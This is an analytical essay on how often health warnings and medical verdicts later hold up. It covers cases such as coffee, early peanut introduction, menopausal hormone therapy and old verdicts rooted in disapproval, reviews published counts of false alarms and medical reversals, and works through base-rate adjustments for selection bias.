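Ten years later the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, listed coffee as "possibly carcinogenic" based on weak evidence linking it to bladder cancer. Heavy coffee drinkers often smoke, and smoking causes bladder cancer. BeverageDaily's *IARC's declassification of coffee 'does not happen often,' ISIC secretary general says* reports that the agency moved coffee to "not classifiable" in 2016, after finding no clear link with cancer and some signs of a lower risk of liver and womb cancer. This apparent protection could also be misleading if people drink less coffee once they feel ill.

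IARC classifies substances by the strength of the evidence rather than the size of the risk, and "not classifiable" does not mean safe. At the time, the agency had put only one substance in its lowest category, "probably not carcinogenic", so it almost never clears a substance it has investigated. A coder therefore has to look at the studies themselves, which are strong enough to judge the warning about coffee wrong. In 2016 the agency also classified drinks above 65°C as probably causing cancer of the oesophagus, but that finding is about heat and applies equally to tea.

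### Peanuts for babies

Doctors in the 1990s were worried about a rise in peanut allergy, which can kill, and keeping peanuts away from babies seemed an obvious precaution. In 1998 British authorities advised that infants with a family history of allergy "should avoid peanuts until 3 years", as *Recent Advances in Management of Pediatric Food Allergy* records, and American paediatricians gave similar advice in 2000. Both countries' authorities withdrew the advice in 2008 and 2009 because studies had repeatedly failed to show that avoiding a food prevented allergy to it.

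By then researchers had noticed that peanut allergy was ten times as common among Jewish children in Britain as among Israeli children of similar ancestry. Israeli babies usually started eating peanut snacks at about seven months, while British babies rarely ate peanuts in their first year. The two countries differ in many other ways, so the comparison suggested but did not prove that eating peanuts early helps prevent the allergy.

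*Randomized Trial of Peanut Consumption in Infants at Risk for Peanut Allergy* (Du Toit, Roberts and colleagues, 2015) describes the test, a trial known as LEAP. The researchers recruited 640 babies between 4 and 11 months old who had severe eczema, an egg allergy or both. They left out another 76 whose skin reacted so strongly to peanut that they were probably already allergic. They randomly assigned the 640 either to avoid peanuts until the age of five or to eat at least 6 grams of peanut protein a week, mostly as a puffed maize snack. At five, nearly all the children ate peanut under supervision, so the diagnosis rarely depended on what parents reported. *Consensus communication on early peanut introduction and the prevention of peanut allergy* gives the combined figures.

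| Skin test at the start | Children assessed | Allergic at five, avoiding group | Allergic at five, eating group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reaction | 530 | 13.7% | 1.9% |
| Mild reaction | 98 | 35.3% | 10.6% |
| All | 628 | 17.2% | 3.2% |

Eating peanuts prevented about one case of allergy for every seven babies. Parents knew which group their child was in, but they seem to have followed instructions, since dust from the children's beds contained about 22 times as much peanut in the eating group as in the other group. Seven babies in the eating group reacted to their first test meal and never started eating peanuts, and nine more stopped later, mostly because of symptoms. The researchers still counted all 16 in the eating group, so they did not improve the result by excluding them.

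The trial did not include babies at low risk. The best evidence for them comes from the period after doctors began recommending early peanuts. *Guidelines for Early Food Introduction and Patterns of Food Allergy* (2025) reports that the share of young American children diagnosed with peanut allergy fell from 0.79 to 0.45 per cent, while the share with any food allergy fell from 1.46 to 0.93 per cent. By subtraction, the share allergic only to other foods fell from 0.67 to 0.48 per cent. That fall is proportionally smaller, but it suggests that something besides early peanuts may have contributed, such as earlier feeding of eggs or a change in how doctors diagnose allergies. An expert quoted by HCPLive (2025) warned that the clinics in the study might not represent the whole country.

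The old advice to avoid peanuts was wrong, and for high-risk babies it increased the risk of allergy. The case also shows that weak evidence can justify even an easy precaution only if there is good reason to think the precaution itself does no harm. Putting a baby to sleep on its back and keeping peanuts out of its food both seem to have almost no downside, but in the LEAP trial avoiding peanuts left 14 more babies in every 100 with a peanut allergy, which people rarely outgrow.

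### Hormone treatment for the menopause

In the 1990s more than one in four American women took oestrogen, either alone or with a progestin, a second hormone that protects the lining of the womb. OPB's *The FDA removes a long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs* (2025) recounts that people assumed the treatment would prevent heart disease and dementia as well as relieve menopausal symptoms. In observational studies women on hormones had less heart disease, but they also tended to be healthier before they started.

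The Women's Health Initiative, a large American research programme, tested the idea with randomised trials. *Risks and benefits of estrogen plus progestin in healthy postmenopausal women* (2002) reports the first, in which 8,506 women aged 50 to 79 took a combined pill and 8,102 took a placebo. The organisers planned to run it for eight and a half years but stopped after about five, because too many women in the hormone group had developed breast cancer and the pill's overall harm exceeded its benefit.

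| Outcome | Risk compared with placebo | Change per 10,000 women a year |
|---|---|---|
| Coronary heart disease | 1.29 | 7 more |
| Stroke | 1.41 | 8 more |
| Blood clot in the lung | 2.13 | 8 more |
| Invasive breast cancer | 1.26 | 8 more |
| Bowel cancer | 0.63 | 6 fewer |
| Hip fracture | 0.66 | 5 fewer |

On the trial's overall index, the pill caused 19 extra serious events per 10,000 women a year, or about one for every hundred women who took it for five years. It did not change the death rate. These risks are small, but they are a good reason not to give healthy women the pill to prevent disease. A second trial, which tested oestrogen alone in women who had had a hysterectomy, ended early in 2004 after showing more strokes and no protection for the heart.

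Prescriptions fell sharply at every age, and in 2003 the FDA began adding a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, to all oestrogen products. But the women in the trials were 63 on average, whereas American women reach menopause at 51 on average and usually want treatment for hot flushes around then.

*Postmenopausal hormone therapy and risk of cardiovascular disease by age* (2007) later broke the results down by age. Among women within ten years of menopause, those on hormones had 6 fewer cases of heart disease per 10,000 a year, while among women 20 or more years past it, those on hormones had 17 more. The first figure could easily be due to chance, and the trend fell short of the researchers' own standard for significance. It also came mainly from the trial of oestrogen alone, as NEJM Clinician points out. Hormones raised the risk of stroke by about a third, with no clear difference by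 age.

*Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Diseases in Women With Vasomotor Symptoms* (2025) looked only at women with moderate or severe hot flushes or night sweats. It found no clear effect on heart and artery disease among those in their fifties. Among those aged 70 and over, oestrogen alone roughly doubled the risk and the combined pill roughly tripled it, though there were fewer than 400 women in that age group.

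In November 2025 the FDA asked manufacturers of menopausal hormone therapy to take heart disease, breast cancer and dementia out of the boxed warning (FDA, 2025). Labels for pills and patches still warn of heart disease and breast cancer outside the box, and oestrogen-only pills and patches keep the boxed warning about womb cancer. The FDA removed the dementia warning altogether because the trials behind it had enrolled only women of 65 and over. The new labels also suggest considering treatment for women under 60 or within ten years of menopause. The agency approved the first six labels in February 2026 (Contemporary OB/GYN, *FDA updates labels on multiple menopausal hormone therapies*, 2026) and three more, for patches, in October.

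The FDA was mainly concerned that the warning frightened off women who would benefit. It put the number of American women aged 45 to 64 at 41 million and cited a finding that about 34 per cent of women that age have moderate or severe hot flushes. That is about 14 million women, but only about 2 million had a prescription in 2020. Some of the other 12 million may know the risks and prefer to put up with hot flushes, so the gap doesn't show how many the warning misled.

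In *WHI responds to FDA removal of black box warning on hormonal therapies* (2025), the researchers who ran the Women's Health Initiative trials took no position on the boxed warning itself. They said that no trial of similar size had changed the balance of risks, and that the combined pill raised the risk of breast cancer at every age. They accept hormones for moderate or severe hot flushes, at the lowest dose and for the shortest time needed, whereas the FDA has removed the recommended limits on dose and duration from the box.

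The coding sheet lists this verdict as partly right. It was right about older women who took hormones to protect their hearts, but too broad when doctors applied it to women in their early fifties with severe symptoms. The trials also never tested the vaginal products that carried the same warning. The case for removing breast cancer from the boxed warning on the combined hormone pill is weaker, because that risk doesn't disappear in younger women.

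Renewed enthusiasm for hormone therapy could also go too far. VCU Health describes a new study in which women who started hormones around menopause had 22 per cent fewer heart attacks, strokes and similar events than women who didn't. But the women in this study chose their own treatment, as did those in the studies that misled doctors before 2002.

Withdrawing a warning can itself be a mistake. In the 1990s, many American doctors dropped the warning that taking opioids for long-term pain could cause addiction, and health agencies had to restore it after overdose deaths rose sharply.

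### Verdicts based on disapproval

| Condemned behaviour | Harm claimed | Evidence offered | What overturned the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality | Mental disorder | Psychiatrists' accounts of patients and prisoners | Evelyn Hooker's blind comparison of gay and straight men (1957); American psychiatrists dropped the diagnosis in 1973 |
| Left-handedness | Low intelligence, criminality | Counts in prisons and asylums | Large studies found almost no difference in intelligence |
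| Masturbation | Insanity, blindness, wasting | Case histories; asylum doctors saw patients doing it | Surveys in the 1940s found that nearly all men had done it, most without ill effects |
| Higher education for women | Infertility, nervous collapse | A few case histories, in a book of 1873 | A survey of 705 American graduates (1885) found them about as healthy as other women |

All four verdicts relied on evidence from people who were already in trouble. If nine men in ten masturbate, then about nine in ten male asylum patients will too, and a doctor who sees only patients may take the habit for the cause of their illness. Comparing the patients with ordinary people would have exposed the error. Hooker avoided this error by giving psychological tests to 30 gay and 30 straight men, none of them in treatment. Experts who read the results without knowing which men were gay could not tell the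 two groups apart.

Disapproval can also create misleading evidence. In 1991 Diane Halpern and Stanley Coren reported that left-handed Californians died nine years younger on average than right-handed ones. But many older people had been left-handed as children until parents and teachers made them switch. Most of the remaining left-handers were young, so those who died mostly died young. The gap would have appeared even if left-handers lived as long as everyone else.

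Regret is unreliable for the same reason. Many gay men told psychiatrists that they wanted to change, at a time when they could lose their jobs or go to prison. A coder who concluded from this that they were mistaken would have misapplied the own-standards test, which requires full information, including the fact that they were not ill.

### How the verdicts would have fared at the time

| Verdict | Where it was weakest when it formed |
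|---|---|
| Saccharin, 1977 | Step 2: strong evidence of harm in rats, none in people |
| Coffee, 1981 and 1991 | Steps 2 and 4: weak links that smoking or a poor comparison group could explain |
| Early peanuts, 1998 | Step 2: expert opinion, with no good evidence of harm |
| Hormone treatment, 2002 | No serious failure for women like those in the trial; no good evidence for many others |
| The four based on disapproval | Step 1: not accepted choices; Step 2: no fair comparison with ordinary people |

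The four verdicts based on disapproval fail at step 1, because most people already disapproved of these behaviours, or had never accepted them, before doctors gave a medical reason. Strictly, they don't belong in the count, although they are among the best-known examples of societies getting such judgments wrong. Left-handedness and homosexuality also aren't choices in the usual sense. A count of how often condemnation of any kind is right would have to include all four, and would probably give a lower figure.

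Saccharin is the false alarm that a careless coder would most likely have recorded as a settled verdict. The evidence against it came from experiments, did not depend on disapproval, and showed more tumours at higher doses. But GRADE lowers the rating of evidence from one population when the question concerns another, and rats are very different from humans. No one had yet worked out the rival explanation, that the tumours depended on the chemistry of rat urine, so it had not been ruled out. A coder following the rules would have recorded the verdict as unsettled.

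The verdict on hormones could have passed every step. The trial assigned 16,608 women by chance, so no hidden trait was likely to explain its results. That makes its relative risk of 1.26 for breast cancer credible, though the same figure would mean little in a study of women who had chosen hormones for themselves. Breast cancer diagnoses in the United States also fell in 2003, soon after women stopped taking the pills. The mistake was in the first row of the sheet, where the coder records the population. The verdict would have been right if the coder had written "women of 50 to 79 taking the combined pill to prevent disease", but "women taking hormones" would have made it too broad.

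The coding sheet is so cautious that in 1970 it would have left the true warning about babies sleeping on their fronts unsettled, as it would the false alarm about saccharin in 1977. Studies of people hinted at the difference, because the early ones on sleeping position pointed towards harm and the one on saccharin, in diabetics, did not.

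## What existing counts of right and wrong verdicts found

Several groups of researchers have taken a large batch of old warnings, medical practices or research findings and counted how many held up. Unlike a list of famous cases, such a count gives a rate, but often not the one needed here. Researchers would have to start with a set of verdicts to learn how often verdicts are right, or with a set of accepted choices to learn how often those are mistakes, but most started with something else.

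### Warnings that critics called false

In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) investigated how often governments had regulated against risks that did not exist. They searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation" and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that someone had called a false alarm, most of them from a handful of authors.

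Hansen and Tickner later published the full list and explained how they had judged each case. They looked first for reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then for reviews by national agencies, and used individual studies only if they found neither. They counted a case as a genuine false alarm only if a regulator had acted against the suspected risk and there was "high confidence", which they set at 67 per cent or more, that the risk was not there.

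| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| Unsettled ("the jury is still out") | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | Coffee and cancer of the pancreas |
| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Hair dyes and cancer |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

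None of the other three false alarms warned against something ordinary people were doing. In 1971 American officials had farmers plant extra maize because they expected a crop disease to return in force, but it didn't. In 1976 the government set out to vaccinate the whole country against a swine flu epidemic that never came. The FDA refused for years to approve more uses of radiation to kill germs in food, although reviewers repeatedly found the treated food safe to eat.

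The researchers sampled complaints about warnings, and only 4 of the 88 complaints held up under a strict test, so the figure is not the share of warnings that are false. One reason so few held up, Hansen and Tickner suggest, is that some companies recruit experts to deny any risk linked to their products, whether or not it is real. Nobody knows how many warnings drew no complaints, or how many of those were true.

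They nevertheless conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed dangers, although their list contains no missed dangers to compare them with. An earlier volume in the same series described many missed dangers, but its editors had picked those cases because someone had ignored a warning. The editors also invited industry representatives to submit examples of needless precaution, and received none they thought suitable. This is some evidence that clear examples are rare, since companies had a strong incentive to supply them.

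The definition of a false alarm also excludes cases that most people would include. In 1998 a study of 12 children led many British parents to refuse the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine for fear of autism. Large studies found no link. Hansen and Tickner don't count this as a false alarm because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. They leave out the coffee scare of 1981 for the same reason, though the coding sheet records that warning as overturned. But not all 11 unregulated alarms were false. One concerned the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that did cause serious infections.

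### How loose was the test for a real risk?

A warning needed strong evidence against it to count as false. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox objected that it needed much less in its favour to count as real. According to Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, the researchers had called many highly uncertain risks real when nobody had shown any harm. He gave several examples of their reasoning:

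- They counted it in favour of a risk that a company had contaminated its own product, or that scientists knew of no safe dose.
- They treated regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions as if they were measurements, including assumptions about how much polluted soil children swallow.
- They treated statistical associations, some of them ambiguous, as established causes.

The verdict on acid rain depends heavily on how the charge is worded. Critics of regulation had written that acid rain posed little or no threat to American forests, crops, lakes or health. In 1996 a government research programme reported no known harm to most forests, but found that acid rain had damaged some sensitive ones, especially spruce and fir at high altitude. Hansen and Tickner counted acid rain as a real risk. A coder who had first written down the charge that acid rain was killing the country's forests would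 have recorded that charge as partly right.

If Cox is right, some of the 28 real risks belong with the 32 unsettled ones, which are already the largest group. Even without that change, false alarms could make up anywhere from 6 per cent of cases, if every unsettled warning proved true, to 56 per cent, if every one proved false. These percentages are of the 64 cases that remain after excluding the 24 in the three smaller categories of mistaken complaint.

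### Warnings collected before the answers were known

The sociologist Allan Mazur took his cases from a list that Edward Lawless had compiled for another purpose, in a 1977 book about technologies that caused public controversy between 1948 and 1971. *True Warnings and False Alarms*, Resources for the Future's review of Mazur's book of the same name, reports that he revisited 31 of these cases about a generation later and judged that 18 of the warnings had been valid and 13 had not.

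Of the 31 warnings, 58 per cent were right, although with so few cases the margin of error runs from about 40 to 75 per cent. This count comes closest to measuring how often public warnings are right, because Lawless chose the cases for the controversy they had caused. Scientists had changed their minds about many of them by the time Mazur wrote, so Lawless could hardly have picked them to suit the eventual answer.

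Still, many of these warnings were early reports of a possible danger, not yet verdicts, and most people may never have accepted them. Verdicts that form after decades of research could well be right more often. The list also leaves out warnings that everyone accepted at once and those that nobody noticed, since neither kind causes a controversy. Only some of the cases concern everyday choices. Those named in Resources for the Future's *Does the Media Raise False Alarms About Technological Risks?* include the contraceptive pill, the flavouring MSG and the sweetener cyclamate, but also asbestos, X-rays and the storage of radioactive waste.

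Mazur looked for signs that people could have used at the time to tell true warnings from false ones. Warnings from scientists doing ordinary research at recognised institutions were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or campaigners. Warnings that appeared on their own were true more often than those that appeared amid other health scares. The amount of publicity made no difference. With so few cases, one or two of these patterns could be due to chance. The reviewer also notes an exception to the first pattern in Rachel Carson, who wrote about the dangers of DDT as a journalist.

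Mazur's cases overlap with those of Hansen and Tickner, whose table cites his book as the source for seven alleged false alarms. They accepted none of the seven as a genuine false alarm. They classed mercury in fish and MSG as real risks, two others as alarms that had led to no regulation, one as a partial risk, one as a trade-off and one as unsettled. The unsettled case was the cranberry scare of 1959, over traces of a weedkiller, which the review of Mazur's book calls a false alarm. The two counts therefore differ partly because the researchers applied different standards to the same events. Mazur classed every warning as either true or false, while Hansen and Tickner left more than a third of theirs undecided.

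### Medical practices that failed when tested

Counts in medicine are much larger because researchers regularly test treatments that doctors already use. These counts start from accepted practices, so they give evidence about how often accepted choices are mistakes, but they do not show how often a verdict against a practice is right.

In *A decade of reversal*, Prasad, Vandross and colleagues (2013) read every original article that one leading medical journal published between 2001 and 2010. Of the 2,044 articles, 1,344 concerned a medical practice, and 363 of those tested a practice that was already established. In 146 of the 363 (40.2 per cent), the established practice did no better than an older or lesser treatment, a result Prasad and colleagues call a reversal. In another 138 (38.0 per cent), the practice did better, and the remaining 79 were inconclusive.

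These articles don't show that two fifths of what doctors do is useless, because researchers seldom spend years testing a treatment that nobody doubts, and a leading journal may prefer surprising results. Of the 981 articles in the same set about new treatments, 756 reported that the new treatment beat the standard one. New treatments in general are unlikely to be that much better than established ones, which gives some idea of how much the results depend on which treatments are tested. Researchers usually test a new treatment because they hope it works, and may test an old one because they suspect it doesn't.

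Members of the same group extended the work in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez and colleagues, 2019), which covered JAMA and The Lancet from 2003 to 2017 and the New England Journal of Medicine from 2011 to 2017. This time they included only randomised trials. Two reviewers judged each trial separately, and a third settled their disagreements.

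1. They found 3,017 randomised trials of a medical practice.
2. They removed 1,373 trials of new practices, which left 1,644 of practices that doctors already used outside research.
3. They removed another 1,229 whose results were positive or inconclusive, which left 415 possible reversals.
4. They looked for a systematic review of each practice, and dropped 19 cases in which the review contradicted the trial. That left 396 reversals.

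The 396 reversals come to 24 per cent of the trials of established practices, well below the 40 per cent in the earlier count. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the earlier count included studies that were not randomised and the later one accepted a practice as established even if doctors used it only occasionally. Herrera-Perez and colleagues did not separate positive results from inconclusive ones, so their figures do not show how many practices the trials confirmed.

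A reversal also implies a milder harm than the kind people associate with smoking. For example, American regulators approved the drug bevacizumab for advanced breast cancer in 2008 and withdrew that approval in 2011. It cost $88,000 a year and did not lengthen patients' lives. The main fault in such cases is that patients bear the cost and side effects of a treatment for no gain. Some of the practices may even work. A trial could count as negative if it did not show a statistically significant advantage, and a trial that was too small might miss a modest benefit. Hill's complaint about reading "no significant difference" as "no difference" applies here too.

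Most of the 396 reversals concern drugs, operations and hospital procedures that patients use on a doctor's advice, but some are closer to everyday life. Vitamins and other supplements account for 53. Another reversal concerned wearable exercise trackers. In the trial, people trying to lose weight lost less if they had the device.

### Did the reversals themselves hold up?

The check against systematic reviews is more useful here than the headline number. Each of the 415 trials found that an accepted practice had failed, and a review pools all the trials of that practice. The reviews confirmed the finding in 209 cases, contradicted it in 19 and were inconclusive in 109. The other 78 practices had no review. Reviews that reached a conclusion therefore agreed with the trial in 209 of 228 cases, or about 92 per cent.

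This is one of the few figures that measure how often further checking confirms a charge against an accepted practice. It is probably too high, because Herrera-Perez and colleagues counted a review as confirmation only if it included the original trial, and a large trial can dominate a review's average. They also did not assess the quality of the reviews. Nearly half of the charges had no clear answer either way. All the charges were backed by a randomised trial in a leading journal, and few verdicts on ordinary habits have ever had that support.

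### Recommendations that lasted

Another way to check medical opinion is to see whether experts still hold it a few years later. Mark Neuman and colleagues did this for American heart guidelines, in a study summarised by the American College of Cardiology (2014). They listed all 619 recommendations of the strongest class, meaning that doctors should use the treatment or procedure, from 11 guidelines published between 1998 and 2007. Four reviewers then looked for each recommendation in the next version of its guideline.

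Of the 619 recommendations, the next versions of the guidelines kept 495, or 80 per cent, omitted 67 and weakened or reversed 57. Medical Xpress (2014) puts outright reversals at 0.3 per cent, which is 2 recommendations. Retention ranged from 15.4 to 94.1 per cent across guidelines, though the lowest figure has such a wide margin of error that it must come from a guideline with only about a dozen strong recommendations.

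| Evidence behind the recommendation | Share kept |
|---|---|
| Several randomised trials | 90.5% |
| One randomised trial, or observational studies | 81.0% |
| Expert opinion | 73.7% |

After allowing for differences between guidelines, Neuman and colleagues found that recommendations without several trials behind them had more than three times the odds of disappearing or becoming weaker. Such support is uncommon in some fields. *Rigour of development of European Society of Cardiology, American College of Cardiology and American Heart Association guidelines*, which covers 2013 to 2024, found that only 3 to 9 per cent of recommendations had the strongest level of evidence in fields including heart-rhythm disorders and diseases of the heart valves.

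A recommendation can survive a revision without being right, because the same organisations wrote both versions, often only a few years apart, and may have had no new evidence to consider. A dropped recommendation may not have been wrong either, since it might have become too obvious to mention. The original recommendations were also endorsements that told doctors what to do, so the study measures how well approval lasts, but not disapproval.

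### Conclusions about liver disease

Thierry Poynard, a French liver specialist, followed medical conclusions over a much longer period. In *Truth Survival in Clinical Research*, Poynard, Munteanu and colleagues (2002) took one main conclusion from each of 474 articles about cirrhosis and hepatitis published between 1945 and 1999. Six liver specialists read the conclusions in random order, without knowing the date, the authors or the kind of study, and sorted them into true, obsolete and false. Obsolete conclusions were not wrong, but later work had made them irrelevant.

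Sixty per cent of the conclusions were still true, 19 per cent were obsolete and 21 per cent were false. The half-life, the time after which half of the conclusions no longer stood, was 45 years. Poynard, Thabut and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2009 and got the same percentages and half-life (*Hirsch Index and Truth Survival in Clinical Research*, 2010).

The agreement is less reassuring than it seems. In the 2010 figures, 85 per cent of conclusions survived for 20 years but only 52 per cent for 40. Even at the slower rate of the first 20 years, about 20 of the 285 true conclusions (7 per cent) should have failed between 2000 and 2009, but the panel moved only three out of the true group. Its members may have stuck to their earlier answers because they had been asked to change them only where necessary, and a change needed the support of three out of five. Poynard and colleagues acknowledge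 that there is no "gold standard" for scientific truth and that they relied on a majority vote. Their figures therefore show how far specialists in the 2000s agreed with earlier ones, which is the circularity problem again.

The most surprising result in the 2002 paper was that only 57 per cent of conclusions from meta-analyses survived for 20 years, compared with 85 per cent of those from randomised trials and 87 per cent of those from non-randomised studies. Meta-analyses pool the results of several studies, and doctors usually trust them more than single studies. Conclusions from high-quality studies lasted no better than those from low-quality ones. These results are hard to reconcile with Neuman's finding that recommendations based on several trials lasted best.

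Part of the conflict seems to come from how Poynard and colleagues dated the failures. In 2002 they treated every false or obsolete conclusion as if it had failed in 2000, whenever that had really happened. They estimated survival by the Kaplan–Meier method, in which each failure at a given age reduces the estimated survival rate by the fraction

1 / (number of conclusions still being followed at that age).

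Suppose that a meta-analysis from 1982 was refuted in 1987, and that 60 meta-analyses had been followed for at least 5 years but only 5 for at least 18, since none dated from before 1980. Recording the failure when it happened, at age 5, reduces estimated survival by a sixtieth, whereas recording it in 2000, at age 18, reduces estimated survival by a fifth. The same error distorted the estimates for the other kinds of study less, because many of those studies were decades old.

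After critics pointed out the problem with dates, Poynard and colleagues estimated the year in which each conclusion had failed. In the 2010 paper, the survival of conclusions at 25 years was 87 per cent for meta-analyses, 92 per cent for randomised trials and 87 per cent for other studies. Differences of that size could easily be due to chance. They wrote that their earlier findings about what predicts survival had not changed, but their new figures for meta-analyses no longer support the old result.

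Neuman's finding is biased in the other direction. The American College of Cardiology's commentary calls the study "brilliant if somewhat obvious", because guideline panels give the most weight to recommendations backed by several trials and are unlikely to change them without several more. Such recommendations would tend to last even if they were no more accurate than the rest. Better evidence probably makes a conclusion last longer, but neither study is an unbiased test of that.

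One of Poynard's results still held after the correction. Negative conclusions, such as that a treatment makes no difference, lasted much better than positive ones. After 50 years, 72 per cent of the negative conclusions still stood, compared with 40 per cent of the positive ones. Much of the gap arose because positive conclusions went out of date more often. The panel rated 25 per cent of them obsolete, compared with 2 per cent of the negative ones.

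The 92 per cent agreement between reversals and later reviews may not apply to verdicts against habits such as smoking. A reversal is usually a negative conclusion, that a treatment gives no added benefit, whereas a verdict against a habit is a positive conclusion, that it does harm. If positive conclusions are generally more fragile, verdicts of harm may hold up less often than reversals do.

### Withdrawn cancer listings and drug warnings

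Official lists of hazards come closer to verdicts, because each entry is a public judgment that something is dangerous. The National Toxicology Program's *15th Report on Carcinogens* (2021) has 256 listings of things known or "reasonably anticipated" to cause cancer. The program has removed at least five others, including saccharin, because scientists came to doubt the evidence against them. It removed some more, including cycasin, a plant poison, because no Americans were exposed to them, which is not evidence that they are safe.

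Five withdrawals against 256 current listings is about 2 per cent. This is a minimum rate of withdrawal and a poor estimate of the rate of error. A false listing stays in place until someone does the research needed to overturn it, and few substances attract as much research as saccharin did.

IARC, which made one such withdrawal on coffee, has an online database that could support a better count. In 2026 it listed 135 agents as carcinogenic, 98 as probably carcinogenic, 329 as possibly carcinogenic and 498 as not classifiable. The database also keeps superseded judgments, so a researcher could count the classifications the agency had lowered and those it had raised. Some agents are marked as a "personal habit", which would allow a separate count for everyday choices. The database does not provide these totals.

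Drug warnings show a similar pattern. *Safety of up to 140 Daily Applications of Recombinant Human Platelet‐Derived Growth Factor (rhPDGF‐BB) Onto Skin Wounds*, a 2025 review of the safety evidence on one wound treatment, reports that the FDA added 65 boxed warnings in a decade to an existing 151 and removed only nine, about 4 per cent of the 216. The paper notes that the FDA has no fixed rules for removing a boxed warning and that removing one is generally thought to require much stronger evidence than imposing one, which probably explains why so few were removed.

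Regulators revise the labels of cancer drugs more often. *New Serious Safety Warnings for Targeted Anticancer Agents* (2025) followed 37 such drugs after approval. The number of boxed warnings rose for ten of them, fell for four and stayed the same for 23. Seventeen of the drugs never had a boxed warning, so the number could have fallen for only 20, and it fell for a fifth of those. That is far more than 4 per cent, but the sample is tiny, and regulators may remove a warning because doctors have learned to manage a real side effect.

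### What the main counts sampled

None of the four main counts started with a list of common habits that people had come to condemn, chosen without regard to how the evidence turned out. A count of verdicts on everyday choices would need such a list. Correcting the four counts for how researchers picked cases, and for how long errors take to come to light, cannot make up for not having one.

| Count | What the researchers sampled | Result | What it bears on | Verdicts on everyday choices? |
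|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hansen and Tickner | Warnings that critics had called false alarms | 4 of 88 genuinely false | How often such complaints are justified | No. Some cases involve everyday choices, but only those that critics had singled out |
| Prasad and colleagues | Established medical practices tested in one journal | 146 of 363 reversed, 138 reaffirmed | How often accepted practices fail when tested | No. The choices are mostly doctors' |
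| Neuman and colleagues | Strong recommendations in heart guidelines | 495 of 619 kept | How long experts' endorsements last | No. The recommendations approve of treatments |
| Poynard and colleagues | Published conclusions about liver disease | 284 of 474 still true | How long research findings last | No. Most concern treatment and diagnosis |

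## Working out a base rate from the counts

A *base rate* is the share of cases in a defined group, the *reference class*, that turned out a given way, such as the share of verdicts that later evidence supported. Without a fair sample of everyday choices, we can only estimate a base rate for them by adjusting the counts that exist. Each adjustment requires an assumption, and some of these assumptions change the result severalfold.

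### Which cases to divide by

Hansen and Tickner found that 4 of the 88 warnings critics had called false alarms really were false alarms. The rate depends on which of the other cases are included in the denominator.

| Cases included | Treatment of the doubtful ones | False alarms | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 88 | None counts as false | 4 of 88 | 5% |
| Real risks and genuine false alarms | Left out | 4 of 32 | 12.5% |
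| All 88 | Half of the 32 unsettled warnings count as false | 20 of 88 | 23% |
| Real risks, genuine false alarms and unsettled warnings | Half of the unsettled count as false | 20 of 64 | 31% |
| Real risks, genuine false alarms and alarms that led to no regulation | All the unregulated alarms except the Dalkon Shield count as false | 14 of 43 | 33% |

Dividing by 88 counts every unsettled warning as not false. Leaving them out assumes that they will eventually split the same way as the settled ones. They probably include a larger share of false alarms, because it is usually harder to show that something is harmless than that it does harm. Counting half of them as false is arbitrary, but it raises the rate from 12.5 to 31 per cent. If Cox is right that some of the "real" risks are uncertain, the rate among settled cases rises too. Moving 10 of the 28 to the unsettled group would make it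 4 of 22, or 18 per cent.

The denominator is easier to choose in cancer research. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis of high-impact oncology journals* identified 64 trials in which an established practice failed. That is 1 per cent of the 5,592 articles in the journals, 4 per cent of the 1,542 randomised trials and 13 per cent of the 495 trials that tested an established practice. Only the last figure measures how often established practices fail when tested, because the larger totals include articles that could not have found a reversal.

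The definition of an error matters as much as the denominator. The study of American heart guidelines gives an error rate for expert advice of 20 per cent if we count every strong recommendation that did not survive revision, 9 per cent if we leave out those that disappeared, and almost zero if we count only outright reversals.

### Why a list of alleged errors is not enough

The 88 complaints are not a sample of all warnings, whichever denominator is used. For 28 of them, Hansen and Tickner cite the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*. That review included scares about small but real risks that someone had exaggerated or had not weighed against the benefits. Hansen and Tickner called an alarm false only if there was no risk, so many of these cases could not count as false alarms. The 88 also leave out true warnings that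 these critics did not dispute, such as the one about babies sleeping on their fronts.

Suppose critics are c times as likely to list a false warning as a true one. The odds that a listed warning is false are then c times the odds among all warnings. Among the settled cases, the odds are 4 to 28, or 1 to 7. Nobody has measured c. If it is 3, the odds among all warnings are 1 to 21, and 4.5 per cent are false. If it is one third, the odds are 3 to 7, and 30 per cent are false. A value below 1 is possible because companies might well fight hardest against true warnings, which are the most likely to lead to lasting restrictions.

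### Selective memory

People who judge verdicts by the cases they have heard of face the same problem. Let r be the share of verdicts that are right, and suppose people retell each wrong verdict k times as often as each right one. The share that looks right is then

r / (r + k(1 – r)).

If 80 per cent of verdicts are right and people retell the wrong ones four times as often as the right ones (k = 4), the share of right verdicts among those retold is 0.8 / (0.8 + 4 × 0.2) = 0.5. If people mostly forget the wrong verdicts and retell them only a quarter as often (k = 0.25), the share is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2) = 0.94.

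| True share right | Looks like, if k = ¼ | Looks like, if k = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 20% |
| 80% | 94% | 50% |
| 95% | 99% | 83% |

The true odds that a verdict is right are the odds in the stories multiplied by k. If half of the famous verdicts were right, and k is known only to lie between a quarter and 4, the true share is somewhere between 20 and 80 per cent.

The value of k probably depends on who tells the stories. A group that campaigns against health scares will keep retelling the saccharin story for decades. A health agency describing its own history is more likely to mention smoking. Few people today have heard of the claim, in an 1873 book, that higher education would make women infertile, so the general public may well have forgotten more wrong verdicts than it remembers.

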